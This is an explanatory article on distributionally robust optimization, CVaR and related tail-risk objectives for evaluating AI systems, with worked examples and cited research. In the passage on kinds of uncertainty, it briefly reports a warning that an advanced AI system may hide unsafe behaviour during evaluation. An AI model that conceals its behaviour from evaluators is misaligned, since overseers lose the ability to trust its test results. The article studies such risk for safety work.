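# Distributionally robust optimization and tail-risk objectives such as CVaR in AI safety

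## The average, the worst case and the objectives between them

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions and training machine-learning systems when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are uncertain. Ordinary training picks the system that does best on average over the data at hand, whereas DRO picks the one that does best on average after the probabilities have shifted against it, within limits the designer sets beforehand. Related methods, called tail-risk objectives, keep the probabilities as they are but average only over the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over, for example, the worst 5 percent of cases. These methods come mostly from operations research and finance. They interest people who work on AI safety because a system can perform very well on average and still, rarely,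 do something very harmful.

All of these objectives start from a loss, a number that is higher the worse a system's output is on a given input. Some losses only record whether an answer is right (0) or wrong (1), while others measure how harmful it is. A probability distribution describes how often each input occurs, and the expected loss is the average loss weighted by those probabilities. Since nobody can observe the whole distribution of future inputs, engineers collect a sample and minimize the average loss on it. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is the ordinary way to train. The sample also supplies the reference distribution, the baseline for measuring any shift. In the simplest case, this distribution gives each of n examples the weight 1/n.

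The way losses are summarised can change which of two systems looks better. In a hypothetical example, system A gives 100 responses, of which 90 have a loss of 0, nine have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 50. System B has a loss of 0.7 on every response.

| Summary of the losses | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all responses | 0.59 | 0.7 | A |
| Average over the worst ten | 5.9 | 0.7 | B |
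| Largest loss | 50 | 0.7 | B |

A's lead on the average is fragile because a single response supplies 50 of the 59 units of loss in its record. Suppose the severe failure is slightly more common in use than in the test, and the additional failures replace harmless responses. At 1.22 cases in a hundred instead of one, A's expected loss reaches 0.7, which eliminates its lead.

### Three problems side by side

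Let θ be the adjustable parameters of a system, z an input, and ℓ(θ, z) the loss on that input. P is the reference distribution, and E_P is the average under P. The designer chooses θ to minimize one of the following quantities.

| Problem | Quantity to minimise | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | E_P[ℓ(θ, z)] | one distribution P |
| Worst case | the largest ℓ(θ, z) over all possible inputs z | the range of possible inputs |
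| DRO | the largest E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] over all distributions Q in a set | the set of distributions |

The set in the last row is the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey of the field, present DRO as a response to criticisms of the other two objectives. The average-case problem assumes that P is exactly right, and it amplifies the effect of small errors in P. When one compares many candidate systems on the same sample, the winner does well partly because it is good and partly because it is lucky on that sample, so its loss tends to be higher in use than in the test. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers usually call it overfitting.

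The worst-case problem needs no probabilities, but it treats every possible input alike, however far-fetched. If a chatbot accepts any text, all the candidate models probably give a terrible answer to some prompt, in which case the largest loss is no basis for choosing between them.

DRO averages the loss within each distribution and takes the worst case across the distributions in the ambiguity set. This is often described as a game in which the designer commits to θ, and an imagined opponent called nature then picks the distribution with the highest expected loss for that θ. The phrase "game against nature" is old. *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* describes a stock manager who faces unknown demand as playing a "sequential zero-sum game against nature". Nature is just a device for computing a maximum, and Kuhn and colleagues call that computation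 nature's subproblem.

Many ambiguity sets have a radius, which limits how far a distribution in the set may lie from the reference distribution P. With radius zero, the set contains only P, and DRO is the average-case problem. If the set instead contains every distribution over the possible inputs, DRO becomes the worst-case problem. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on the single worst input, because an average loss can't exceed the largest loss. Increasing the radius doesn't always lead to the worst-case problem, because some kinds of set only reweight the inputs that P already contains and so leave out any input missing from the data, however large the radius.

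Systems A and B illustrate the objectives between the average and the worst case. If nature may raise the frequency of A's severe failure to 1.1 percent, again at the expense of the harmless responses, A's expected loss is 0.64 and A is still the better choice. If nature may raise it to 2 percent, A's expected loss is 1.09 and B is better. The choice therefore depends on how wrong the designer thinks the data might be. The average over A's worst ten responses is also an objective of this kind. It equals A's highest expected loss, 5.9, when nature may multiply the probability of any response by up to ten.

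### Where the idea comes from

Most accounts trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which deals with a buyer who must order goods before knowing the demand. The buyer knows the mean and variance of demand but not the shape of its distribution, and wants the order with the best guaranteed result.

For example, a shop might buy items for 1 each, sell them for 5 and throw away any left over. If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, Scarf's rule gives an order of 115. This order guarantees an expected profit of at least 360 for any demand distribution with that mean and variance. The minimum occurs when demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. An order of 100 guarantees an expected profit of only 350. If demand followed a normal distribution, the best order would be about 117, so in this case protecting against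 the worst distribution reduces expected profit very little.

For decades afterwards, researchers mostly worked with sets like Scarf's, which contain all distributions with given moments (the mean, the variance and similar quantities). Such sets can include implausible distributions. For example, a demand that is always either 90 or 140 has the same mean and variance as a bell curve, so a moment set that includes the bell curve also includes this demand, even if a shop manager with years of sales records could rule it out at once. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) calls it "curious" to assume that one knows certain moments exactly and nothing else.

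Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal and co-authors (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) with the move to sets that contain every distribution near a reference distribution. The advantage of these sets is that the designer can shrink them as data accumulate. Such a set may be an f-divergence ball, which limits how strongly probabilities can be reweighted, or a Wasserstein ball, which limits how much probability can be moved and how far. Gao and Kleywegt argue for Wasserstein balls because f-divergences ignore the distance between outcomes. Under the Burg entropy, for example, which is an f-divergence, the same amount of probability can be shifted onto an outcome whether it is mild or extreme.

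The word "robust" can mislead because it has a different meaning in robust statistics, where Huber coined the term "distributional robustness". Robust statisticians worry that a few outlying data points are errors and give them less influence, whereas DRO gives the worst points more. A robust statistician might well discard A's loss of 50 as a recording mistake. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators of robust statistics can be recovered by optimising for the best distribution in the set rather than the worst.

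A separate root lies in decision theory. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked whether there are uncertainties to which a person cannot attach definite probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, retell his experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays 100 dollars. People typically do not care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the known urn, a preference called ambiguity aversion. No single probability fits these choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would each have to be less likely than one half.

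Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference for the known urn by supposing that the person holds a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the unknown urn might hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls out of 100, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of 40 percent, against 50 percent for the known urn. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if following this rule, called maxmin expected utility, over some closed and convex set of probability distributions. The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally rated options must be at least as good as either one. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. Another condition is that two options must keep their order when each is mixed,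 in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. If utility is defined as negative loss, maximising the minimum expected utility is the same as minimising the maximum expected loss, which is the DRO problem.

It is debatable how much the theorem supports DRO. It assumes ambiguity aversion without justifying it, and some people deliberately bet on the unknown urn. Kuhn and colleagues collect evidence of ambiguity aversion in insurance markets and even in rhesus macaques, but the fact that an attitude is common does not by itself justify building it into an AI system. The theorem also doesn't help engineers choose which set to use. In the version Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, the set comes from a person's preferences, but an engineer has to construct one from data and guesses about deployment.

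### Why AI safety needs more than an average

Expected loss does count rare disasters, and the 50 in A's record enters the mean in full. There would still be a case for minimising the mean if we knew the true probabilities and had graded every harm correctly, but in practice neither condition holds. Many evaluations report only the share of correct or acceptable answers, which counts a clumsy reply the same as a catastrophe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety work must instead bound both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes because the losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events can outweigh everything else. Aviation designers, for example, aim for catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable record of base rates from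 which to set one. In his pilot reading of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results. He was the only coder, and his 95 percent interval runs from 17 to 69 percent, so this is only weak evidence about common practice.

The problem grows with the number of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query produces one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent.) At a billion queries a day, the same model produces about a thousand.

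They also tested how a normal evaluation can miss rare failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models with between one and about fourteen billion parameters, without using any trick to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, an automatic judge found harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 63.9 percent, about ten points lower. These results are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would by itself flag about 63 percent of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B was 17.9 percent, which suggests that the judge errs less often than that. These models are small,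 and the largest current models may have different rates.

Researchers draw different lessons from such numbers. Angell and colleagues, who estimate rare harms one request at a time, conclude that such estimation is feasible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the accumulation of rare failures as one reason not to expect a general guarantee of good behaviour across open-ended conditions. The two positions are compatible, because one can measure a failure rate on specified requests without knowing which requests will come. An ambiguity set is an attempt to account for that uncertainty as well.

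The right contents of the set depend on why the data might be misleading. The word "robustness" is often used for three kinds of uncertainty that are useful to distinguish here.

Too little data is the mildest of these problems. If A's severe failure has a true probability of 1 percent, a test of 100 independent responses misses it more than a third of the time, and A's measured average loss is then about 0.09. More data from the same source fixes this, and the radius can shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

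More data from the same source reduces sampling noise, but it does not correct for a change in the world. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a reason to treat these two problems separately when forecasting the worst failures in deployment from test-set scores. Noise in the standard estimates typically makes the forecast too high, while a rare kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low.

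The remaining uncertainty is an opponent who deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail. The opponent could also be the model itself, since Navaie warns that an advanced system may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. DRO does not already cover this case, though the word "nature" can make it seem to. Nature is limited by definition to the ambiguity set, while a person trying to get round a chatbot's safety training can type anything.

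## Choosing a tail objective: conditional value at risk

System A's worst ten responses averaged 5.9, which is its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a tail fraction of 10 percent. The tail fraction α is the share of worst outcomes included in the average. The designer has to choose α, and also has to choose between CVaR, the older and simpler value at risk (VaR), and several alternatives that weight bad outcomes differently.

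### Two descriptions of the same tail

VaR at tail fraction α is the smallest number t such that the loss exceeds t with probability at most α. CVaR at α, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in those worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in them.

| Tail fraction α | VaR of system A | CVaR of system A |
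|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 10.8 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 |

At 5 percent, for example, A's worst five responses are the severe failure and four responses with a loss of 1, so CVaR is 54/5 = 10.8. VaR is 1 because only one response in a hundred has a loss above 1. System B has a loss of 0.7 on every response, so its VaR and CVaR are 0.7 at every α. A has a lower VaR than B at 10 percent but is worse on every other measure in the table.

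None of the VaR figures would change if the severe failure had a loss of 50,000 instead of 50. Any rule of the form "99 percent of answers must be acceptable" has the same weakness, because it is a limit on VaR. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) objects that such a rule doesn't distinguish whether a violation in the remaining 1 percent is "merely inconvenience or a disaster".

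Ties between losses need some care. At 5 percent, nine of A's responses have a loss exactly equal to VaR, but only four of them belong among the worst five. Averaging every response with a loss of at least VaR gives 5.9, and averaging only those above VaR gives 50. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, use a definition that counts just enough of the tied outcomes to fill the tail. For a loss L with VaR equal to v, and with 1{L > v} equal to 1 when L exceeds v and 0 otherwise, it is

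CVaR = ( E[L · 1{L > v}] + v · (α − P(L > v)) ) / α.

For A at 5 percent, this is (0.50 + 1 × 0.04)/0.05 = 10.8. Ties are very common in AI evaluations because the grades are usually coarse. They may matter less in finance, where losses are often close to continuous.

### Minimising the tail with one extra variable

CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because the set of worst examples changes whenever the parameters θ change. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this difficulty with the formula

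CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }.

(Their β is 1 minus the α used here.) The number t is a threshold, and the formula adds to it 1/α times the expected loss in excess of t. For system A at 5 percent, t = 0 gives 0.59/0.05 = 11.8, t = 1 gives 1 + 0.49/0.05 = 10.8, and t = 2 gives 2 + 0.48/0.05 = 11.6. The minimum, 10.8, is A's CVaR, and it occurs at t = 1, which is A's VaR.

This works in general because the sum is smallest at t = VaR. Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(L > t)/α, because only outcomes above the threshold contribute to the excess. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes lie above t, and stops falling once t reaches VaR. Substituting t = VaR and rearranging gives the definition above that allows for ties.

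Minimising CVaR over θ now means minimising over θ and t together. On a sample of n losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the quantity to minimise is

t + (1/(αn)) · Σ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0).

This is an ordinary average with one extra variable, and minimising it also gives VaR, so VaR doesn't have to be computed first. If each loss is a convex function of θ (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is global), the joint problem over θ and the extra variable is convex too. If the losses are linear in θ, as for a portfolio of shares, it becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large scale. Neural network losses aren't convex. The joint problem still has the same minimum as the original, but an algorithm may not find it.

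Rockafellar and Uryasev checked the method on a portfolio of large US shares, small US shares and government bonds, with a required return of 1.1 percent a month and normally distributed returns. They chose this case because the answer was known. When losses are normal and the return requirement is binding, the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest VaR and the lowest CVaR (for α up to 50 percent). CVaR at 5 percent is then the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. CVaR is worth computing when losses are far from normal, as A's are. A normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation would have a CVaR at 1 percent of about 14, whereas A's is 50.

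### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is never higher than another's, its risk isn't higher either.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
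- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche demonstrate this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 4 percent, and α is 5 percent. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0 because it defaults less than 5 percent of the time. The pair loses 100 with probability 8 percent, so its VaR is 100, which exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. The CVaR of each bond is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80, and the CVaR of the pair is 100, which is below the sum of 160.

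The same numbers apply to an AI agent with two tools that each cause a loss of 100 on 4 percent of tasks, never on the same task. A developer who approved each tool because its VaR was zero would have an agent whose VaR is 100.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) refuse to call VaR a risk measure, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. That seems too strong as a general judgement for AI. Subadditivity concerns losses that add up, and losses from failures of AI components often don't. A leaked password and an agent that can run code may do far more damage together than the sum of what each does alone, and a coherent measure applied to each separately does not bound the combined damage. The more dependable reason to want subadditivity is that, together with positive homogeneity, it makes the risk measure convex, and so easier to minimise.

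Coherence also rules out another common choice, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose one system always has a loss of 1, while another has a loss of 1 on 99 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. The second system's loss is never higher, but its mean plus one standard deviation is 1.09, compared with 1 for the first. Both the plain average and the largest loss are coherent, so the four properties still leave more than one objective to choose from.

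### CVaR as a worst case over distributions

Like the average over A's worst ten responses, CVaR at any α is a worst case over reweighted distributions. It equals the highest expected loss over all distributions Q whose density ratio to the reference distribution P is at most 1/α, meaning that no input is more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P.

The proof uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Any loss L is at most t + max(L − t, 0), whatever t is. Taking averages under Q gives

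E_Q[L] ≤ t + E_Q[max(L − t, 0)] ≤ t + E_P[max(L − t, 0)]/α.

The second inequality holds because max(L − t, 0) is never negative and no input is more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P. The bound holds for every t, including the t that minimizes the right-hand side, and that minimum is CVaR. So no permitted Q has an expected loss above CVaR.

Nature can reach this bound by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until the total reaches 1. For system A at α = 5 percent, nature can raise the probability of any response from 1/100 to at most 1/5. It puts 1/5 on the severe failure, which has a loss of 50, and 1/5 on each of four responses with a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8.

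This gives α a second meaning. The average loss in deployment can't exceed the CVaR at 5 percent as long as no input becomes more than 20 times as common as in the reference distribution. CVaR also bounds the average loss for groups of users, because Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average loss over any event with probability at least α is at most CVaR. If queries in some language make up 5 percent of the total, A's average loss on them is at most 10.8, even if nobody knows which queries they are. The bound may be very loose, since A reaches it only if all five of its worst responses are to queries in that language. Like any bound based on reweighting, it also doesn't cover inputs absent from P.

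### Other ways to weight bad outcomes

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and no weight to anything outside it. If all 90 of A's harmless responses had a loss of 1 instead of 0, its CVaR at 5 percent would still be 10.8, although the system would be much worse to use.

Spectral risk measures can avoid this by giving some weight to every outcome and more to the worse ones. A spectral measure is the integral of φ(u) · VaR_u over tail fractions u from 0 to 1, where the weights φ(u) are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never increase with u. CVaR is the special case with φ(u) = 1/α up to α and zero beyond. A simple alternative is half the average loss plus half the CVaR at 5 percent. For A, this is 5.7, and it rises to 6.1 if the harmless responses get a loss of 1. All these measures are coherent. Acerbi and Tasche cite a result by Kusuoka that any coherent measure which depends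 only on the loss distribution can be built from CVaRs at different tail fractions.

A designer can also minimise the average loss while keeping CVaR below a limit. Rockafellar recommends thinking of objectives and constraints in the same terms, since which quantity to minimise and which to cap is often a somewhat arbitrary choice. He considers it "generally ridiculous" to require only that a safety constraint hold on average.

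Entropic risk is (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)], where γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The weight on an outcome grows exponentially with its loss, so at γ = 0.1 a response with a loss of 50 counts about 148 times as much as one with a loss of 0. As γ approaches zero the measure approaches the average, and as γ grows it approaches the largest loss. It's smooth, which suits gradient-based optimisation, but it isn't coherent, because it depends on the units of the loss. At γ = 0.1, doubling every loss raises A's entropic risk from 9.1 to 54. AI evaluations often grade harm on an arbitrary scale, which makes it hard to say what a given γ means.

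Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, removes this dependence by choosing γ automatically. It is the minimum over γ > 0 of (1/γ) · log(E[exp(γL)]/α). EVaR is coherent, and it equals the worst expected loss over all distributions Q whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from P is at most log(1/α). This divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio. CVaR caps the ratio at 1/α everywhere, which keeps its average logarithm at or below log(1/α), so EVaR allows every distribution that CVaR allows, and others. At α = 0.05, the worst-case probability of A's severe failure rises from 1 percent to about 77 percent under EVaR, compared with 20 percent under CVaR.

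| Objective | What it weights | System A |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 5% | the worst 5% equally, the rest not at all | 10.8 |
| Half average, half CVaR | everything a little, the worst 5% more | 5.7 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.1 | everything, exponentially in the loss | 9.1 |
| EVaR, α = 5% | everything, exponentially, with γ set by α | 38.4 |

For most safety evaluations, CVaR or a mixture of CVaR and the average loss seems the more sensible starting point. Both are easy to explain, and neither averages exponentials of the losses, which can let the largest loss in the sample determine nearly the whole result.

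### Choosing the tail fraction

The density ratio gives one way to choose α. If any kind of input could become at most k times as common, α can be set to 1/k, or it can be set to the share of the smallest group that needs protection. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10, 5 and 1 percent as common values in finance. Small changes in α have little effect on CVaR. When α drops from 10 to 9.9 percent, A's CVaR rises only from 5.90 to 5.95, while its VaR jumps from 0 to 1.

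The amount of data limits how small α can be. The natural estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst αn losses in a sample of n, so 10,000 responses provide 100 losses to average at 1 percent but only one at 0.01 percent. If a test of 100 responses misses A's severe failure, the estimated CVaR at 5 percent is at most 1 instead of 10.8. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is still about 3.

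Acerbi and Tasche prove that the estimate converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, provided the average loss is finite. The usual estimate of VaR does not always converge. For example, exactly 10 percent of A's losses are above zero, so the estimated VaR at 10 percent keeps switching between 0 and 1 however large the sample is, while the estimated CVaR converges to 5.9.

Heavy tails slow this convergence. Suppose the probability that the loss exceeds x is x^(−1.5) for x above 1. VaR at 5 percent is 7.4 and CVaR is 22.1, but the variance is infinite. Halving the typical error of the CVaR estimate takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite. If the exponent is −1, CVaR is infinite, although VaR is still finite. A bounded grading scale makes CVaR finite, but only by treating all harms beyond the top grade as equal.

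For AI safety, the more serious problem is that the failures of greatest concern may be far rarer than any practical α. A failure with a loss of 50 and the one-in-a-million rate from Angell and colleagues' illustration adds at most 0.001 to CVaR at 5 percent, and small changes in ordinary mistakes would outweigh that. With a tail fraction of one in a million, the failure would noticeably affect CVaR, but an evaluator would need 100 million responses to get 100 in the tail. CVaR at 1 or 5 percent is a reasonable objective for failures that happen at roughly those rates, but a poor proxy for rare catastrophes.

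### The dispute over estimating and backtesting

Some statisticians have argued that CVaR's lack of robustness outweighs its advantages over VaR. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) shows that subadditivity conflicts with robustness in the sense of robust statistics. If a clerk mistakenly records A's loss of 50 as 5,000, the CVaR at 5 percent rises from 10.8 to 1,000.8, while VaR stays at 1. This sensitivity matters when an automatic judge does the grading, since one wrong grade can dominate the result. But a measure that hardly reacts to a single extreme loss will also miss most of the effect of a real catastrophe. Having people check the few responses in the tail is probably a better remedy than going back to VaR.

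Another objection concerns backtesting, or checking past risk forecasts against the losses that followed. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that CVaR isn't elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to the forecaster who reports its true value. Squared error does this for the mean, and t + max(L − t, 0)/α does it for VaR, because VaR is the t that minimises its average.

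A small example shows why no such rule exists for CVaR. With α = 5 percent, a system that always has a loss of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a system that has a loss of 5 with probability 1 percent and 0 otherwise. If one existed, a forecast of 1 would get the best expected score for each system. It would also get the best expected score for a service that sends half its queries to each, because the expected score there is the average of the two. But the CVaR of the service is 1.4.

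*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2016) shows that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, although CVaR alone is not, so a forecaster who reports both can be scored properly. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Székely, 2014) argues that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts but not for testing a single one. One of its tests adds up the losses that exceeded the forecast VaR over n days and compares the total with αn times the forecast CVaR.

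The objection matters when a developer publishes a forecast of tail risk and an outside evaluator later checks it against deployment logs. In that case, the evaluator should ask for the VaR forecast as well. The objection doesn't affect using CVaR as a training objective or to compare two systems on the same test set.

Bank regulators made a similar compromise. In its capital rules for market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at 99 percent with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent (α = 2.5 percent). For normal losses the two are almost identical, with VaR 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and expected shortfall 2.34. For the heavy-tailed losses in the example above, VaR is 21.5 and expected shortfall is 35.1, so the new rule requires more capital where extreme losses are more likely. The rules still use VaR for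 backtesting, which counts the days on which losses exceeded it. The committee also requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a past period of financial stress, which changes the reference distribution but not α.

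## Choosing a set of reweighted distributions: f-divergence balls

CVaR at 5 percent covers every shift that makes no input more than 20 times as common. This cap applies to each input separately, so if one rare kind of query becomes 21 times as common, the new distribution falls outside the set even if little else has changed. An f-divergence ball instead limits the total amount of reweighting, so it allows a large change to a few inputs or a small change to many.

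Let r(z) be the density ratio of Q to P at the input z. The f-divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is zero when Q equals P and never negative. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. The choice of f determines the price of each change. The last two columns below give the price of making system A's severe failure more common while all its other responses become rarer in proportion.

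| Divergence | f(t) | From 1% to 2% | From 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.010 | 3.65 |
| Total variation | ½·\|t − 1\| | 0.010 | 0.19 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, so its penalty rises linearly, here by a factor of 19. The KL penalty rises by a factor of about 110 and the chi-squared penalty by 361. A chi-squared ball therefore limits large reweightings of a few inputs more strictly than the other two. CVaR also fits the definition, with f equal to zero up to t = 1/α and infinite beyond.

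A radius means little unless the reader knows which f was used. Some papers define the chi-squared divergence with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², so the same ρ allows twice as much reweighting.

### The Kullback-Leibler ball

Nature's problem over a KL ball looks hard, because it has as many unknowns as there are inputs. It reduces to a problem with one unknown, λ:

worst case = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] }.

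To see why, fix λ and write M for E_P[exp(L/λ)]. Let Q_λ be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each input by exp(L/λ)/M, so that inputs with higher losses gain probability. From the definition of the KL divergence, any Q satisfies

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[L]/λ + log M.

The left side can't be negative, so E_Q[L] ≤ λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ log M. Inside the ball, this is at most λρ + λ log M. The bound holds for every λ, and Q_λ attains it when its divergence from P is exactly ρ. If ρ is too large for any λ to achieve this, the worst case is the largest loss. For A, this happens once ρ reaches log 100, or about 4.6.

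The term λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] is the entropic risk with γ = 1/λ. EVaR is the whole expression with ρ = log(1/α).

At ρ = 0.1, A's worst-case expected loss is 4.1, and the severe failure has a probability of about 8 percent. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the loss is normally distributed, the worst distribution in the ball is the same bell curve shifted up by √(2ρ) standard deviations. With A's mean and standard deviation, this would give a worst-case expected loss of only 2.8. A's one extreme loss has a large effect on the worst case because the KL ball weights losses exponentially.

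### The chi-squared ball and the variance

For the chi-squared ball, the worst case is often just the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the loss under P. Because the average of r − 1 under P is zero,

E_Q[L] − μ = E_P[(r − 1)(L − μ)] ≤ √(E_P[(r − 1)²] · σ²) ≤ √(ρσ²).

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second is the limit on the divergence. Nature reaches the bound with the weights r = 1 + √ρ·(L − μ)/σ, provided none of them is negative. In that case

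worst case = μ + √(ρσ²).

System A has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 4.97, and its weights stay non-negative up to a ρ of about 71. Its worst case is 2.2 at ρ = 0.1 and 5.6 at ρ = 1. System B has no variance, so its worst case is 0.7 for every ρ, and it becomes the better choice once ρ exceeds about 0.0005.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this result to deal with sampling error. They include the factor ½ in the divergence and set the radius to ρ/n for n examples, so their formula is μ + √(2ρσ²/n), where μ and σ² are the sample mean and variance. If all losses lie in an interval of width M, the true worst case falls short of the formula by at most 2Mρ/n. For large samples, the formula is exact with high probability. They also cite related large-sample results by Gotoh and co-authors.

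The worst-case loss is convex in θ whenever the individual losses are, because it is a maximum of convex functions. This is an advantage over the seemingly simpler approach of adding the standard deviation to the training objective directly, since the standard deviation usually isn't convex in θ, even when every individual loss is. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of a loss |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. Its standard deviation has several local minima and levels off when θ is far from all the data, where the loss itself is very large.

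*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) adds that the robust objective is coherent and penalises only the downside, unlike a plain variance penalty. The difference shows up in the earlier example, where the mean plus one standard deviation was 1.09 although the loss never exceeded 1. Reaching 1.09 would require a negative weight on the inputs with zero loss, so the formula no longer applies, and the true worst case over the ball is 1.

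Heavy tails can make the worst case infinite for both balls. If the probability of a loss above x is x^(−1.5), as in the earlier example with a CVaR of 22.1, both worst cases are infinite for any ρ above zero. If the exponent is −3, the chi-squared worst case is finite because the variance is finite, but the KL worst case is still infinite. The worst case computed from a finite sample is always finite, even when the true one is infinite, but it then keeps growing as more data arrive.

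### Pass/fail losses

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p). The chi-squared ball then lets the failure rate rise to

p + √(ρp(1 − p)),

or to 1 if p is above 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1, a failure rate of 0.1 percent can become about 3.3 percent. Because of the square root, a system has to fail a hundred times less often to reduce this figure about tenfold. The corresponding formula for CVaR is min(1, p/α), and for total variation it is min(1, p + ρ) as long as p is above zero.

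| Average failure rate | Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | KL, ρ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 5% | Total variation, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 100% | 15% |
| 1% | 11% | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 13% | 2% | 5.1% |

The size of the worst case varies a great deal between the sets, but they all rank the three systems in the order of their average failure rates. This is true of every f-divergence ball. The smallest divergence that raises the failure rate from p to q comes from multiplying the probability of every failure by the same factor, so it depends only on p and q. For a given q, this divergence falls as p gets closer to q, so the worst case within a ball of fixed size never decreases as p increases. Minimising the worst case therefore can't favour a system that fails more often on average.

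Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a slightly stronger version. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, one classifier has a lower worst-case error rate than another exactly when it has a lower average error rate. A developer who picks training settings by worst-case error rate on held-out data will therefore pick the same ones as one who uses average accuracy.

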